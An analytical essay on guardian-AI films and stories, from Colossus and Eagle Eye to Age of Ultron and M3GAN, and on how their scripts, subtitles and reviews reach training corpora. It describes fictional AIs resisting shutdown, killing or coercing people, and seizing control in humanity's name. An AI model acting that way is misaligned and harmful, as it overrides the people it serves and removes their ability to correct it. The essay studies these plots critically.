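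In *I, Robot*, the robot company's central computer, VIKI, decides that people who fight wars and poison the planet can't be trusted with their own survival. It uses the new robots to impose a curfew, accepting that some people will die and everyone will lose some freedom. VIKI's reasoning depends on the First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. That gives robots a duty to protect, and if a robot takes "a human being" to mean "humanity", it can weigh a few people against everyone else. Sonny, a robot whose maker left it free to disobey the laws, sees the logic of the plan but rejects it as heartless, which is much the same answer Vision gives Ultron.

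Asimov had already used a milder version of this idea. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in his collection *I, Robot* (1950), the computers that plan the world's economy seem to make small errors. Stoddard describes how each error turns out to damage powerful men who oppose the machines. The computers do a little harm to a few people for humanity's benefit, and Asimov presents this as a good thing.

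In *Eagle Eye* (2008), directed by D. J. Caruso, the guardian is again a Pentagon computer, a surveillance system called ARIIA. It advises against bombing a suspected terrorist because the identification is only 51 per cent certain. The President goes ahead, civilians die, and attacks on Americans follow. ARIIA concludes that the government has become the danger to the people. It plans to kill the President and most of his possible successors so that the defence secretary, who had agreed with its advice, will take charge. It gets ordinary people to help by threatening them over the phone, in one case with harm to a woman's young son.

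ARIIA has the strongest justification of any of these machines, since it was right about the strike and the government ignored it. Its plan would still kill a roomful of people, most of whom had no part in the decision. The film-makers seem to have been thinking of the American "war on terror", with its drones and wiretaps, so a state machine could still be frightening without the Cold War.

### Four changes that only partly hold

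The guardian stories show no clear move from government to private makers. Forbin works for the President in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), while Gemma works for a toy company in *M3GAN* (2022) and Stark works for nobody. But Williamson's humanoids, built by a lone inventor, were already on sale in 1947, and Skynet has a private manufacturer too. *Eagle Eye* has a government guardian nearly two decades after the Cold War, and nobody knows who built Mother.

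Stoddard complicates the 1947 counterexample by reading the humanoids as a symbol of a socialist state with a planned economy, because they end up owning every business. Underhill's creditors at the bank soon answer to the robots, so the Humanoid Institute is a private company only until it has abolished private companies. This reading explains the property assignments very well and the brain surgery fairly well. It leaves out the crib on the ranch, which Williamson himself thought gave the story its emotional force, and an overprotective mother has little in common with a socialist state.

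The reason people accept the guardian has hardly changed: it promises to take over a tiring or frightening duty. Stark wants the Avengers to be able to go home. Gemma's sales pitch offers parents relief from nagging. The humanoids' brochure shows a woman bent over a stove and then relaxing while a robot serves her. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the basis for Sargent's film, the President is eager to give up the burden of the nuclear arsenal.

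The second apparent change, the machine's move from the missile silo into the home and into a body, is less of a break than it looks. *M3GAN* has a doll at the bedside and *I Am Mother* has a robot folding paper animals, but one of the humanoids had already opened Underhill's kitchen door and tried to take his hat. Colossus involves itself in Forbin's sex life. He persuades it that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress so that they can plot in private, and when it asks how many nights a week he requires sex, they settle on four. Ultron, the most recent global defence system in these films, still goes after nuclear launch codes before he resorts to using a city as a weapon.

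Guardian machines seem to have moved from demanding obedience to replacing people. Colossus says, "Obey me and live or disobey me and die," but it needs people to go on living because it means to cure their diseases and end their famines. Mother wipes out the existing humans and grows others. Ultron wants humanity to evolve or make way. M3GAN replaces only one person, Gemma, as Cady's guardian.

A difference in the danger may explain part of the shift from restraining people to replacing them. If the danger is nuclear war, a machine can remove it by taking away the weapons, and people can stay as they are. If the danger is human nature, the machine would have to restrain people forever, and one with enough power might prefer to start again. Colossus also calls man his own worst enemy, but promises that this will change because "I will restrain man". VIKI takes the same view in 2004, and both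 machines use force to keep people in order. M3GAN returns to restraint in the sequel with its bunker. Replacement appears in two of the three recent films and in none of the older guardians, since Skynet was exterminating people in 1984 but on its own behalf. This pattern is suggestive, but the number of films is small for a historical claim.

The machines' voices have changed too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts Colossus, "emotionless, arrogant", with the neurotic computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Colossus's flat synthetic speech is very different from M3GAN's singing to a grieving child or Mother's gentle voice. But Williamson's humanoids already purr and coo in high silver voices, telling Underhill not to fear their power, and Ultron, though recent, sounds clever and bad-tempered rather than caring. Cold voices seem to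 have been typical of films from one period, perhaps because computers were then large, expensive and remote, and few people had ever talked to one.

In its last speech, Colossus tells Forbin that people will eventually come to regard it with love, and he answers, "Never!" M3GAN wins Cady's love within days. Colossus can control the world only by threatening it, so everyone knows it is dangerous. M3GAN gains its hold on Cady by being good company, and for weeks the adults think things are going well.

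### Giving up control, and losing it

The difference that holds up best of the five is that the makers of the older guardians give up control deliberately. Forbin seals Colossus inside a mountain, behind a radioactive moat, so that no enemy can tamper with it, which means he can't either. The essay *Colossus* calls it implausible that both superpowers would hand over their missiles irrevocably. But the idea follows the logic of nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate works best if the enemy believes that nobody can call it off, and a computer that the President could overrule might look like a bluff. The people of Klaatu's planets reason the same way about Gort. Sledge, who had just seen a war, made his robots impossible for anyone to change, himself included, so that no future warmonger could misuse them.

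Gemma, by contrast, believes that she has an off switch, and Stark believes he is running a test. Neither would have agreed to build a machine they couldn't shut down. They lose control through haste, secrecy and bad engineering, so their stories are more like industrial accidents. *WarGames* is already somewhat like this. Its engineers only wanted missiles that would launch on order, and they find out too late that the silos would treat a shutdown as the loss of headquarters and fire. *I Am Mother* can't be compared on this point because it never shows the people who built the robot.

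This also affects who gets the blame. When a government decides, after much thought, to put a machine beyond human reach, the fault is spread over a whole policy, whereas an inventor who skips the tests is one person to be angry with. In *Captain America: Civil War* (2016), a mother whose son died in Ultron's attack on Sokovia confronts Stark about it. No such scene would make sense with Forbin, although he is at least as responsible. Still, a story could put all the blame on the inventor as early as 1947, as Sledge's fifty years of guilt show.

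The older guardians are also more likely to win. The humanoids and Colossus are in charge at the end, and Klaatu leaves with his threat still in force. VIKI, ARIIA and Ultron all lose, M3GAN loses her body, and among the later machines only Mother gets what she wants. The reason may be money more than changing ideas about machines. *Colossus* did very badly, taking $308,828 in the cinemas tracked by the trade paper *Variety*. *WarGames*, in which the world survives, took $124.6 million on a budget of $12 million. *Age of Ultron* belongs to a series that needed its heroes alive for the next film. Williamson's editor, John W. Campbell, wanted a different ending for the novel that followed "With Folded Hands". Kirkus Reviews describes the novel as more hopeful, though Stoddard isn't sure whether its favorable view of the humanoids is meant sincerely or as a grim joke.

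### What a limit does

*Terminator 2* is the best film to compare with *M3GAN*, because its machine has nearly the same order. The resistance captures a Terminator, a killing machine in human form, reprograms it to protect the young John Connor and sends it back to 1995. Like M3GAN, it has one child to protect and no instructions about anybody else. John discovers that it also has to obey him. In a car park, two men come to help John because they think he is in trouble. The machine is about to shoot one of them in the head when John knocks the gun aside. He tells it that it can't go around killing people. When it asks why, he can't think of a reason and tells it to trust him.

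After John Connor makes it promise not to kill, the Terminator in *Terminator 2* kills nobody. It shoots a guard in the legs and remarks that he will live. Later it fires a heavy machine gun at a crowd of police cars, and its display shows zero human casualties. The machine, the child and the task are the same as before, and only the limit on killing is new. The limit works even though nobody has explained the morality behind it. M3GAN also behaves much better once it has Gemma's inhibitor, though by then it claims to have had a change of heart.

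The ban on killing in *Terminator 2* holds because the machine obeys John, the boy it is protecting, even when it disagrees. It warns him that going to fetch his mother is a mistake, then goes anyway. M3GAN, by contrast, ignores Cady's shutdown command. The ban would have been little use if the Terminator could have dropped it once it became inconvenient. Cameron also never makes the machine choose between killing someone and losing John.

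The exact form of the ban also matters. The humanoids say they can't injure any human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another", and VIKI has the First Law. Both rules let the machine compare one harm with another, so its own estimate of the danger decides what it may do. John's order requires no such estimate. An absolute ban on killing would have saved Brandon, Celia and the people in Mother's world, but it would have done little to restrain the humanoids, who don't kill, and Underhill would still have ended up with his hands folded.

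*Big Hero 6* (2014), a Disney cartoon, nearly reverses the comparison. Baymax is an inflatable nursing robot built by Tadashi, a student who dies in a fire. Tadashi's fourteen-year-old brother, Hiro, gives the robot armour and a second chip with fighting moves. When Hiro learns who caused the fire, he removes Tadashi's chip and orders Baymax to destroy the man. The robot, until then unable to hurt anyone, nearly does it. Hiro's friends put the chip back. When Hiro tries to remove it again, Baymax refuses to let him and asks whether killing the man would improve Hiro's emotional state.

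Both robots have a child's feelings to look after, but Baymax checks whether violence would actually help, which M3GAN never asks about Celia. The comparison isn't perfect, because Tadashi's chip holds the whole nursing program as well as the ban on injury, so removing it turns Baymax from a guardian into a weapon obeying an angry boy. That scene shows that a machine that takes orders from a child is only as safe as the child, unless some orders are out of bounds, a danger that *Terminator 2* passes over.

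Writers choose the machine's limit and the film's ending together. Disney wasn't going to release a film in which the robot nurse kills people, and the plot of *M3GAN* depends on a careless order. Gentle guardians date back at least to *Forbidden Planet* (1956), in which Robby the Robot seizes up when its owner tells it to shoot a man. These films can show only what their makers thought would make a machine's kindness believable, which was repeatedly something the machine will not do.

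*The Wild Robot* (2024), which Chris Sanders adapted from Peter Brown's book, adds another kind of limit by giving the guardian a job that ends. Roz, a household robot, washes up on an island with no people, accidentally crushes a goose's nest and is left with one surviving egg. The gosling takes Roz for its mother, and a possum explains that it must learn to eat, swim and fly before the winter migration. Roz protects animals, so this isn't strictly a story about guarding people, but the feelings are much like those in *M3GAN*. Roz gets attached, and the gosling is furious when it learns what happened to its family. After months of preparing it to migrate, Roz lets it fly south with the other geese. Gemma's order to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm has no such end, so M3GAN would still have been following it when Cady was forty.

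## Which texts of the films reach training data

A film produces several kinds of text, which differ in how much of the story they contain and how easily developers can collect them. Release dates also matter, since *Age of Ultron* is old enough to be in the best-documented training corpora, while *M3GAN* came out after their developers had stopped collecting text.

| Kind of text | What it holds | Examples |
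|---|---|---|
| Screenplay draft | Dialogue, speakers and stage directions, which may differ from the film | Green's 2016 draft of *I Am Mother* |
| Viewer's transcript | Dialogue from the finished film | Scraps from the Loft, for *M3GAN 2.0* |
| Quotation page | Selected lines | Movie Quotes and More, for *M3GAN* |
| Subtitle file | Speech in short, timed pieces | Uploads to OpenSubtitles.org |
| Encyclopedia article | The plot in a few hundred words, then cast, production, takings and reception | Wikipedia, for all three |
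| Fan wiki | Long retellings, with separate pages for characters and events | Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki, for *Age of Ultron* |
| Trope page | The story broken up by storytelling convention | TV Tropes, for all three |
| Review | Opinion and premise, usually without the ending | Critics' own sites, for all three |
| Interview | What the makers intended, in their own words | Cooper on *M3GAN*, Sputore on *I Am Mother* |

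### Scripts, transcripts and subtitles

A screenplay contains the most information about a film, because its stage directions describe who does what to whom. Differences from the finished film help to distinguish a real screenplay from a transcript that a viewer has typed up and posted as "the script". For example, Green's draft of *I Am Mother* includes a cockroach that isn't in the film.

Some pages contain film dialogue in other forms. Zhangyue's chapters of *Age of Ultron* are prose, and Shmoop comments on selected speeches from the same film. In interviews, the filmmakers sometimes paraphrase the dialogue, as Cooper does with Gemma's order. If a model's training data included all of this, it would contain several versions of the same line, with nothing to mark the one used in the film.

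A subtitle file holds much less than a screenplay. *OpenSubtitles2018*, a paper by Lison, Tiedemann and Kouylekov on a large collection of these files, gives the usual limits as two lines of 40 to 50 characters that stay on screen for one to six seconds, so subtitlers shorten what the actors say. Ordinary files also rarely name the speaker, and they leave out the action, which can make a scene look quite different. Subtitles would include Ultron's assurance to J.A.R.V.I.S. that it is here to help but omit the attack that follows, and in *M3GAN* they would include Gemma's order but omit the nail gun. Files for viewers with impaired hearing hold slightly more, since they also describe sounds.

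### From a subtitle website into The Pile

The best-documented route from film to training data starts at OpenSubtitles.org, where volunteers share subtitle files. Pixel Envy's blog post *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles* quotes Alex Reisner of The Atlantic on how this works. Users copy subtitles from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and internet streams with software that reads text from images, then upload the results.

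Researchers on machine translation wanted subtitle files because the same film often has them in many languages. Lison and colleagues describe the 2018 release of their collection, which has 3.7 million files in 60 languages. They split the text into sentences and corrected more than nine million words that software had probably misread, four million of them in English.

In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, put the English subtitle files into The Pile, an 825 GiB corpus for training language models. The paper describing the corpus, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), gives two reasons for including subtitles. They are a source of natural dialogue, and they expose a model to fiction in a form other than prose, which might help it with tasks such as screenwriting.

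*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) counts 446,612 subtitle documents. EleutherAI discarded the metadata, so the files don't include a film's title, year or genre. A model trained on the dialogue of *Age of Ultron* could identify the film from the characters' names. *I Am Mother* would be harder to identify because its main characters are called Mother and Daughter.

Biderman and colleagues write that they have "no idea" how old the Pile's subtitles are. EleutherAI almost certainly used the 2018 release of the collection, although its paper cites a publication from 2016. The Pile has 446,612 subtitle documents, and Lison and colleagues list 447,000 English files in the 2018 release and 322,000 in the 2016 release. The newest subtitles they mention are from 2017.

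That rules out the subtitles of *I Am Mother* and *M3GAN*, which came out later, but those of *Age of Ultron* may be in The Pile. According to Rotten Tomatoes, the film has been available to stream since September 2015, which left more than two years for somebody to upload them. Somebody very likely did, given the film's popularity. The main Cold War films are also old enough.

The Pile may even contain several subtitle files for *Age of Ultron*. The 447,000 English files cover about 140,000 films and television episodes, a little over three each, and popular titles presumably have more. The Pile has nearly all of the 447,000, so EleutherAI can't have kept only one file per title. The copies would have different line breaks and mistakes, but the dialogue would be much the same.

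### The Atlantic's investigation

In November 2024, Reisner reported in The Atlantic that he had downloaded a data set containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*, a post on the legal-research blog beSpacific, quotes Reisner as writing that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and other companies have used the data set to train AI. He found dialogue in it from every film nominated for the Academy Award for Best Picture from 1950 to 2016.

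The collection Reisner describes seems to be the same one that EleutherAI used. His two figures total 138,000, close to the 140,000 English titles in the 2018 release, and his list of Best Picture nominees ends where it should for a collection that ends in 2017. According to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, the wider data set also includes books and YouTube captions, as The Pile does. So the 2024 report describes text from 2017 or earlier, and is not evidence that *M3GAN* or *I Am Mother* reached any model through this route.

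Reisner's main additions were publicity and a list of companies. Biderman and colleagues had already named two 2021 papers whose models were trained on data that included The Pile's subtitles. One was by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, so that company's use of film dialogue had been public for almost three years. But few people outside the field read datasheets. After the Atlantic article, other journalists looked for their own subjects in the data, and Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) reported on films by Ken Burns and Ava DuVernay.

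A company can use The Pile without using every part of it. Biderman and colleagues list the large model that Microsoft and Nvidia built together (Kharya and Alvi, 2021) as using The Pile's Wikipedia, books and web pages, but don't list it as using the subtitles. Nvidia may have used the subtitles for something else, so this doesn't contradict Reisner. The Atlantic now gives a similar warning about its search tool for YouTube videos. A video's presence in a data set doesn't prove that a company trained on it, since the company could have left it out (beSpacific, *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI*, 2025).

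### Newer subtitles

The collection has roughly doubled in size since 2018. OPUS, the website that distributes it, now lists about 7.7 million files and 40 billion words and punctuation marks. *OpenSubtitles devtest*, a repository that accompanies a 2026 paper by Tiedemann and Luo, sets aside the subtitles from 2024 for testing translation systems and offers the rest of the 2024 release as training data.

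All three films fall within the dates of this release, but *M3GAN 2.0*, which came out in June 2025, does not. Developers who trained a language model on the whole release would include *M3GAN*'s dialogue in many languages. In the 2018 collection, 29 per cent of titles already had subtitles in at least ten languages. The training data could therefore contain Gemma's order in Polish, Turkish and Portuguese, with each translator deciding separately how to translate "harm".

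Developers can get recent film dialogue from the release in bulk for free. But it was made for machine translation, and its existence doesn't show that an assistant has trained on it.

### Wikipedia and the open web

The Pile includes the whole English Wikipedia as of 1 March 2020, which is late enough for articles on *Age of Ultron* and *I Am Mother*. The Hollywood Reporter announced *M3GAN* in July 2018, but the film had no cast until October 2020, so Wikipedia could at most have mentioned it as a film in development.

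Two other parts of The Pile come from the open web. Pile-CC consists of 55 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Biderman and colleagues describe the selection as a "tiny fraction" of the archive that EleutherAI chose arbitrarily and filtered heavily, so any particular review of *Age of Ultron* is probably missing, although some of the hundreds may be included. OpenWebText2 has 17 million pages that Reddit users had linked to by April 2020. EleutherAI kept only links with a score of at least three, which probably favours pages about popular superhero films over pages about *I Am Mother*, a small Australian film on Netflix.

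EleutherAI finished collecting its web pages by September 2020, too early to include reviews of *M3GAN*. A corpus with web pages from 2023 or later could include reviews, fan pages and interviews about all three films.

The software used to extract text also affects what reaches a corpus. Gao and colleagues used jusText, which removes menus and other clutter from web pages. It looks for blocks of running text, so a review in full paragraphs is more likely to survive than a page of one-line quotations. A screenplay stored as a PDF may be lost entirely, because jusText works on ordinary web pages. The screenplay of *I Am Mother* could therefore be harder to get into a corpus than a review, even though it is the fullest record of the film.

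*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus containing only public-domain and openly licensed text. The subtitles of a Marvel film are neither, so they shouldn't be in it, but Wikipedia and many fan wikis are openly licensed. A model trained only on this kind of text could therefore learn the plot of *Age of Ultron* but very little of its dialogue. Training on the subtitles in the Pile, a separate corpus, would instead give it much of the dialogue and little description of the plot.

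### How much text each film might contribute

Most of the evidence about how much text on each film reaches training data is indirect. In copies saved in 2026, Wikipedia's article on *Age of Ultron* has about 281,000 characters, compared with 62,000 for *M3GAN* and 15,000 for *I Am Mother*, a ratio of about 19 to 4 to 1. These figures include web addresses and other markup that a developer would normally remove. Rotten Tomatoes counts 370 critics' reviews of *Age of Ultron*, 315 of *M3GAN* and 75 of *I Am Mother*, a ratio of about 5 to 4 to 1.

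These two measures can be combined into a single estimate using The Pile's weights. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they considered better, so in one full run through the corpus a model trains on Wikipedia three times, the subtitles one and a half times and Pile-CC once. Suppose a corpus built today had the same size and weights, and contained every review in the Rotten Tomatoes count, the three Wikipedia articles and one English subtitle file for each film.

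If each review is as long as the average page in Pile-CC, which is 4.33 KiB or about 700 words (a KiB is roughly a thousand characters), the 370 reviews of *Age of Ultron* come to about 1,600 KiB. The Wikipedia article adds 274 × 3, or about 820 KiB. Subtitle files in The Pile average about 30 KiB, but most are for television episodes, so 60 KiB is a reasonable guess for a feature film. The subtitles therefore add 60 × 1.5, or 90 KiB.

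| Text, in KiB after weighting | *Age of Ultron* | *M3GAN* | *I Am Mother* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' reviews | 1,600 | 1,360 | 325 |
| Wikipedia article | 820 | 180 | 45 |
| One subtitle file | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 2,510 | 1,630 | 460 |

On these assumptions, *Age of Ultron* contributes about five and a half times as much text as *I Am Mother*, and *M3GAN* about three and a half times as much. Together the three films make up roughly one part in 285,000 of the corpus. Only experiments can show whether such a small share could change how a model behaves.

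The total for *Age of Ultron* is probably too low because it leaves out fan wikis, trope pages, forum posts and video captions, and Marvel's fans have written a great deal. But much of that extra text isn't about a guardian plot, since the original comic-book Ultron has no mandate to protect anyone. Similarly, the doll's dance in *M3GAN* became an internet joke, and many people who wrote about it had little interest in why she kills.

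The length of a film's Wikipedia article is a poor measure of how much a model could learn about its plot. All three articles summarise the story in a few hundred words, and the rest of the *Age of Ultron* article is mainly about the cast, production and reception. The 19 to 1 ratio in length therefore mostly reflects how much there is to report about the making of a Marvel film.

Review counts are a better measure, since most reviews at least describe the premise, but Rotten Tomatoes prints only a sentence or two from each review and links to the rest. A crawler has to get the full text from the critic's own site, which may have closed or gone behind a paywall since 2015. The counts also keep growing. Critics were still adding reviews of *Age of Ultron* in 2022, so *M3GAN* may still catch up. The site's 250,000 or more audience ratings for *Age of Ultron* are a poor measure of the amount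 of text, because a rating doesn't have to include a written review.

### What outsiders can't check

Developers of the leading models don't publish full lists of their training text. Even the name of a data set may not identify its exact contents. "OpenSubtitles" could mean the 2018 release, which can't include *M3GAN*, or the 2024 release, which can.

Developers also remove duplicates in different ways. For OpenWebText2, EleutherAI compared whole documents and dropped near-copies. This removes copies of a fan page on other sites, but the studio's synopsis can remain on dozens of pages if the text around it differs. A stricter method that removed repeated passages would affect the three films' synopses most and the reviews very little. Keeping only one subtitle file per title would remove most of the subtitle files for *Age of Ultron*.

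The weights can also change the ratio between the films. If a developer relied much more heavily on Wikipedia, the ratio would move towards 19 to 1 in favour of *Age of Ultron* over *I Am Mother*. If a developer wanted more dialogue, it would move closer to 1 to 1, because subtitle files for films of similar length are similar in size.

Researchers can search the text of an open corpus such as The Pile directly instead of relying on proxies, but counting mentions of the films by name is difficult. A search for "Ultron" also picks up half a century of comics. The spelling "M3GAN" is distinctive, but many people write "Megan", and the subtitles may use that spelling too. A search for *I Am Mother* that ignores capital letters also returns ordinary phrases such as "I am mother to three boys".

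## What synopses, reviews and fan pages keep of the plot

Most people who write about a film have to leave out most of it. A studio's publicists won't give away who dies, a critic with a few hundred words usually assumes that readers haven't seen the film, and someone adding it to a database may want only one sentence. A model trained only on their writing would miss the parts of the guardian plot they left out.

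### The five steps in fifteen texts

Five texts per film are enough to show how this happens: the studio's synopsis, the plot summary in the film's encyclopedia article, two reviews, and a page by fans or volunteers.

For *M3GAN*, the synopsis comes from Universal and the fan page from TV Tropes. The reviews are Katie Walsh's *Killer-doll horror-comedy ‘M3GAN’ is delightfully deranged* (2023) in the Los Angeles Times and one from the same month in the Irish Times. For *Age of Ultron*, the synopsis comes from Disney+ and the fan page again from TV Tropes. Kim Newman (2015) reviewed the film for the British Film Institute and Jessica Gibson (2015) for Christianity Today.

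For *I Am Mother*, the official synopsis is the one JoBlo reprinted, and the fan page is the English entry on TheTVDB, a volunteer-edited database. The reviews are Jennifer Green's *Parents' Guide to I Am Mother*, written for an organisation that advises parents about films, and The Daily Dot's *‘I Am Mother’ is a smart, dystopian coming-of-age story*. The table covers only the opening summary of The Daily Dot's review.

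In the table, "yes" means the text states the step, "hint" means the text only alludes to it, and a dash means the step is missing. For *I Am Mother*, repopulating the Earth counts as the mandate.

| Text | Mandate | Threat judgement | Violence | Loss of control | Outcome | Who or what gets the blame | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M3GAN*: Universal | hint | – | hint | – | – | Gemma's decision, by implication | – |
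| *M3GAN*: encyclopedia | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | A short circuit | – |
| *M3GAN*: Irish Times | – | – | yes | – | – | The doll's bond with Cady | We depend too much on our phones |
| *M3GAN*: Los Angeles Times | – | – | hint | hint | – | Gemma, who ignores warnings | We trust machines too much, and parents don't know what they teach |
| *M3GAN*: TV Tropes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Mostly Gemma | Technology can't replace parenting |
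| *Ultron*: Disney+ | hint | – | yes | hint | – | Stark, gently | – |
| *Ultron*: encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Nobody directly | – |
| *Ultron*: Newman | – | – | yes | – | hint | Nobody | – |
| *Ultron*: Gibson | yes | yes | yes | yes | hint | Human sin | People can choose good although they are fallen |
| *Ultron*: TV Tropes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Mostly Stark | AI is a gamble |
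| *Mother*: official synopsis | yes | – | – | – | – | Nobody | – |
| *Mother*: encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Mother | – |
| *Mother*: Jennifer Green | hint | hint | hint | – | – | Nobody | Questions for families to discuss |
| *Mother*: The Daily Dot | yes | – | – | – | – | A plague | – |
| *Mother*: TheTVDB | yes | – | – | – | – | Mother, for lying | – |

Another reader might mark a few cells differently. The fifteen texts were picked by hand, so they can illustrate how a plot gets shortened but not how often other texts leave out each step. Measuring that would take a random sample from an open corpus, marked independently by at least two people.

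Only four of the fifteen texts include all five steps, and all four are long and reveal the ending. The encyclopedia's summary of *M3GAN* omits only Gemma's order. It describes the doll as a companion for lonely children that begins to target threats to Cady after a short circuit. A reader who knows the film only from this summary would reasonably conclude that a fault made the doll start protecting Cady.

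Nine of the texts mention the violence, but only six mention the judgement that leads to it. This is what one would expect if short versions kept the killing and left out the reasons. *I Am Mother* is an exception because its short versions leave out the killing and keep the machine's task.

### How *I Am Mother* loses its killer

Netflix's announcement that it had bought *I Am Mother* and the film's official synopsis both describe Mother as "a robot designed to repopulate the earth after the extinction of humankind". Neither gives a cause for the extinction, and both present the robot as there to repair the damage. The synopsis ends by raising doubts about Mother's intentions, without indicating what those intentions might be. Screenwest's page presents Mother more favourably, calling the robot kindly.

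Synopses of *I Am Mother* reasonably leave out who caused the extinction, since revealing it would spoil a twist, but the omission can lead others to supply their own cause. The Daily Dot's reviewer attributes the extinction to "a mysterious plague", perhaps because Mother's cover story to Daughter is that the world outside is contaminated.

Jennifer Green's review is more careful but does something similar. Green writes that the film suggests "the failure of the human species was inevitable". In the draft screenplay this is Mother's opinion, and Mother has an obvious interest in believing it. Green doesn't attribute it to Mother, so the machine's threat judgement reads like the film's own view of humanity. She also contrasts the competent, principled Daughter with the "angry, defensive" stranger, which is roughly how Mother would describe them.

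TheTVDB's volunteers come closest to a warning. Their English sentence calls Mother manipulative and says it has been lying to the girl, but doesn't say that it has killed anyone. Their Italian and Portuguese versions also leave out the lies, and a Portuguese tagline promises that Mother will keep the girl safe. A model that saw only the short texts about *I Am Mother* would learn a story about a robot rebuilding humanity and a girl who begins to doubt it. It would need one of the longer texts to learn that the robot is a guardian that turns lethal.

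### Ultron's turn in fewer and fewer words

On screen, at least eight things lead Ultron to turn on its makers: Stark's fear, the three-day deadline, the secrecy, the unknown mind in the gem, the empty laboratory, the recorded phrase about peace, the war footage and J.A.R.V.I.S. suggesting a shutdown.

The versions below all cover that moment. The word counts include only the sentences about Ultron's creation and turn.

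| Version | Words | Causes that remain | Why Ultron turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson's review | 138 | The gem's mind, the phrase about peace, nobody watching | It takes the worst possible meaning from Stark's wish to protect the world |
| Encyclopedia plot summary | 46 | The gem's mind, secrecy | It believes it has to eradicate humanity to save the Earth |
| TV Tropes, main sentence | 35 | None | It wants to make the world safer by forcing it to evolve |
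| Theme Ontology, a database of story themes | 29 | None | It "got out of control" |
| Disney+ synopsis | 22 | None | None given, beyond a vow of "world peace" |
| Dolby's film page | 13 | None | "Things go awry" |

Dolby, the cinema-sound company, seems to have shortened an older synopsis of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. *Official Synopsis for Avengers* (James, 2014) reprints the version Marvel released seven months before the film, in which Stark jump-starts a dormant peacekeeping program, things go wrong, and a villain with terrible plans appears. Dolby's sentence stops before the villain, so it mentions Ultron only in the film's title.

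Summaries keep Stark's good purpose more reliably than any other part of the plot, and even the 13-word version mentions a peacekeeping program. They leave out everything between the purpose and the disaster, and join the two with a word such as "but" or "when". In Theme Ontology's sentence, for example, Stark builds an AI to defend the Earth, "but it got out of control". The sentence doesn't include a mistake by Stark that a reader could learn from. Readers who ask why a defence program would try to exterminate humanity have to supply their own answer, and the easiest one is that AIs do this sort of thing.

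The shorter versions also add to the plot and change it. TV Tropes adds a motive that Ultron never gives when it wakes up, which is to act before someone like Thanos, the villain of the later films, destroys the planet outright. Theme Ontology calls Stark a "lone genius", which leaves out Banner's involvement, and says Ultron is trying to establish machines as the dominant beings on Earth. That is a fair summary of Ultron's final threats but a poor account of its first ones.

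A long account doesn't necessarily preserve the causes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has a long and clever entry on Avengers: Age of Ultron, but most of it is about how Marvel keeps its characters in order. It states Ultron's purpose and turn in one sentence, then describes Ultron lifting Sokovia to build robots in peace, whereas in the film Ultron lifts the city to drop it. The entry also quotes the Noah speech with one word changed. In Shmoop's version, Ultron promises that the human race "will have" every opportunity to improve, but the encyclopedia prints "had". The slip turns a conditional threat into a verdict that Ultron has already reached.

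Newman's review is also several hundred words long and never mentions why Stark built Ultron. He is writing for people who know the comics and is more interested in how Whedon handles so many heroes, so Ultron is just the "robot baddie". That is a good choice for a film magazine, but it gives readers no reason for Ultron to be evil except that the genre needs a villain.

Fan pages sometimes keep details that other sources omit. TV Tropes records that "Peace in our time" later becomes "Peace in my time", which shows Ultron's goal drifting. But the same page has a much longer passage on whether the falling city would work as a weapon, including a calculation that it would have about one three-millionth of the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

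### What reviews of *M3GAN* are about

Reviews of *M3GAN* obscure the doll's motive in a different way, by giving several incompatible ones. The Irish Times' critic writes that the doll's bond with Cady drags it into "ruinous acts of revenge". That changes the plot slightly, since a guardian kills to prevent harm rather than to avenge it. Walsh hints at jealousy when she says that neither M3GAN nor Cady likes to share toys. AwardsWatch's *‘M3GAN’ review* says that the doll was ordered to protect Cady from anybody and "the robot took it literally". The subheading of The A.V. Club's *M3GAN Review* describes Gemma as an engineer "who creates a killer guardian for her young niece", which sounds as if she made it lethal on purpose.

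These reviews of M3GAN are mostly about things other than the plot. Rife mentions that M3GAN is "fiercely protective", mainly to distinguish the doll from Chucky, whose owner is one of his victims, but she doesn't describe any killings. She grants that the film is technically about grief and a creation that surpasses its creator, but thinks it is more about one-liners, black comedy and the unsettling way the doll moves. Walsh calls it a comedy first and a horror film second. Crooked Marquee's reviewer accepts that cinema has given plenty of warnings about AI and asks, "have they ever been this much fun?"

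The Rotten Tomatoes consensus on M3GAN begins "Unapologetically silly and all the more entertaining for it". The page also prints Universal's synopsis twice, and the synopsis describes what happens only as "unimaginable consequences". Neither text mentions a killing, but the page has ten studio clips, starting with the dance and including ones titled "Killing the Neighbor" and "Killing The Bully".

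Universal put M3GAN's dance in the first trailer in October 2022, nearly two months before the premiere, after some debate about saving it for the cinema. People were therefore joking about M3GAN online when few of them could have known why the doll kills.

All this silliness weakens the warning in one respect, because a critic who treats the doll as camp is telling readers not to take it as a forecast. The jokes also crowd out Gemma's mistakes, which are the useful part of the plot. None of the lessons in the table is about writing a better order or keeping a copy of the logs where the doll can't reach it. TV Tropes does describe Gemma as too lazy to give M3GAN a moral compass, but the lessons it lists are about parenting and facing emotional pain.

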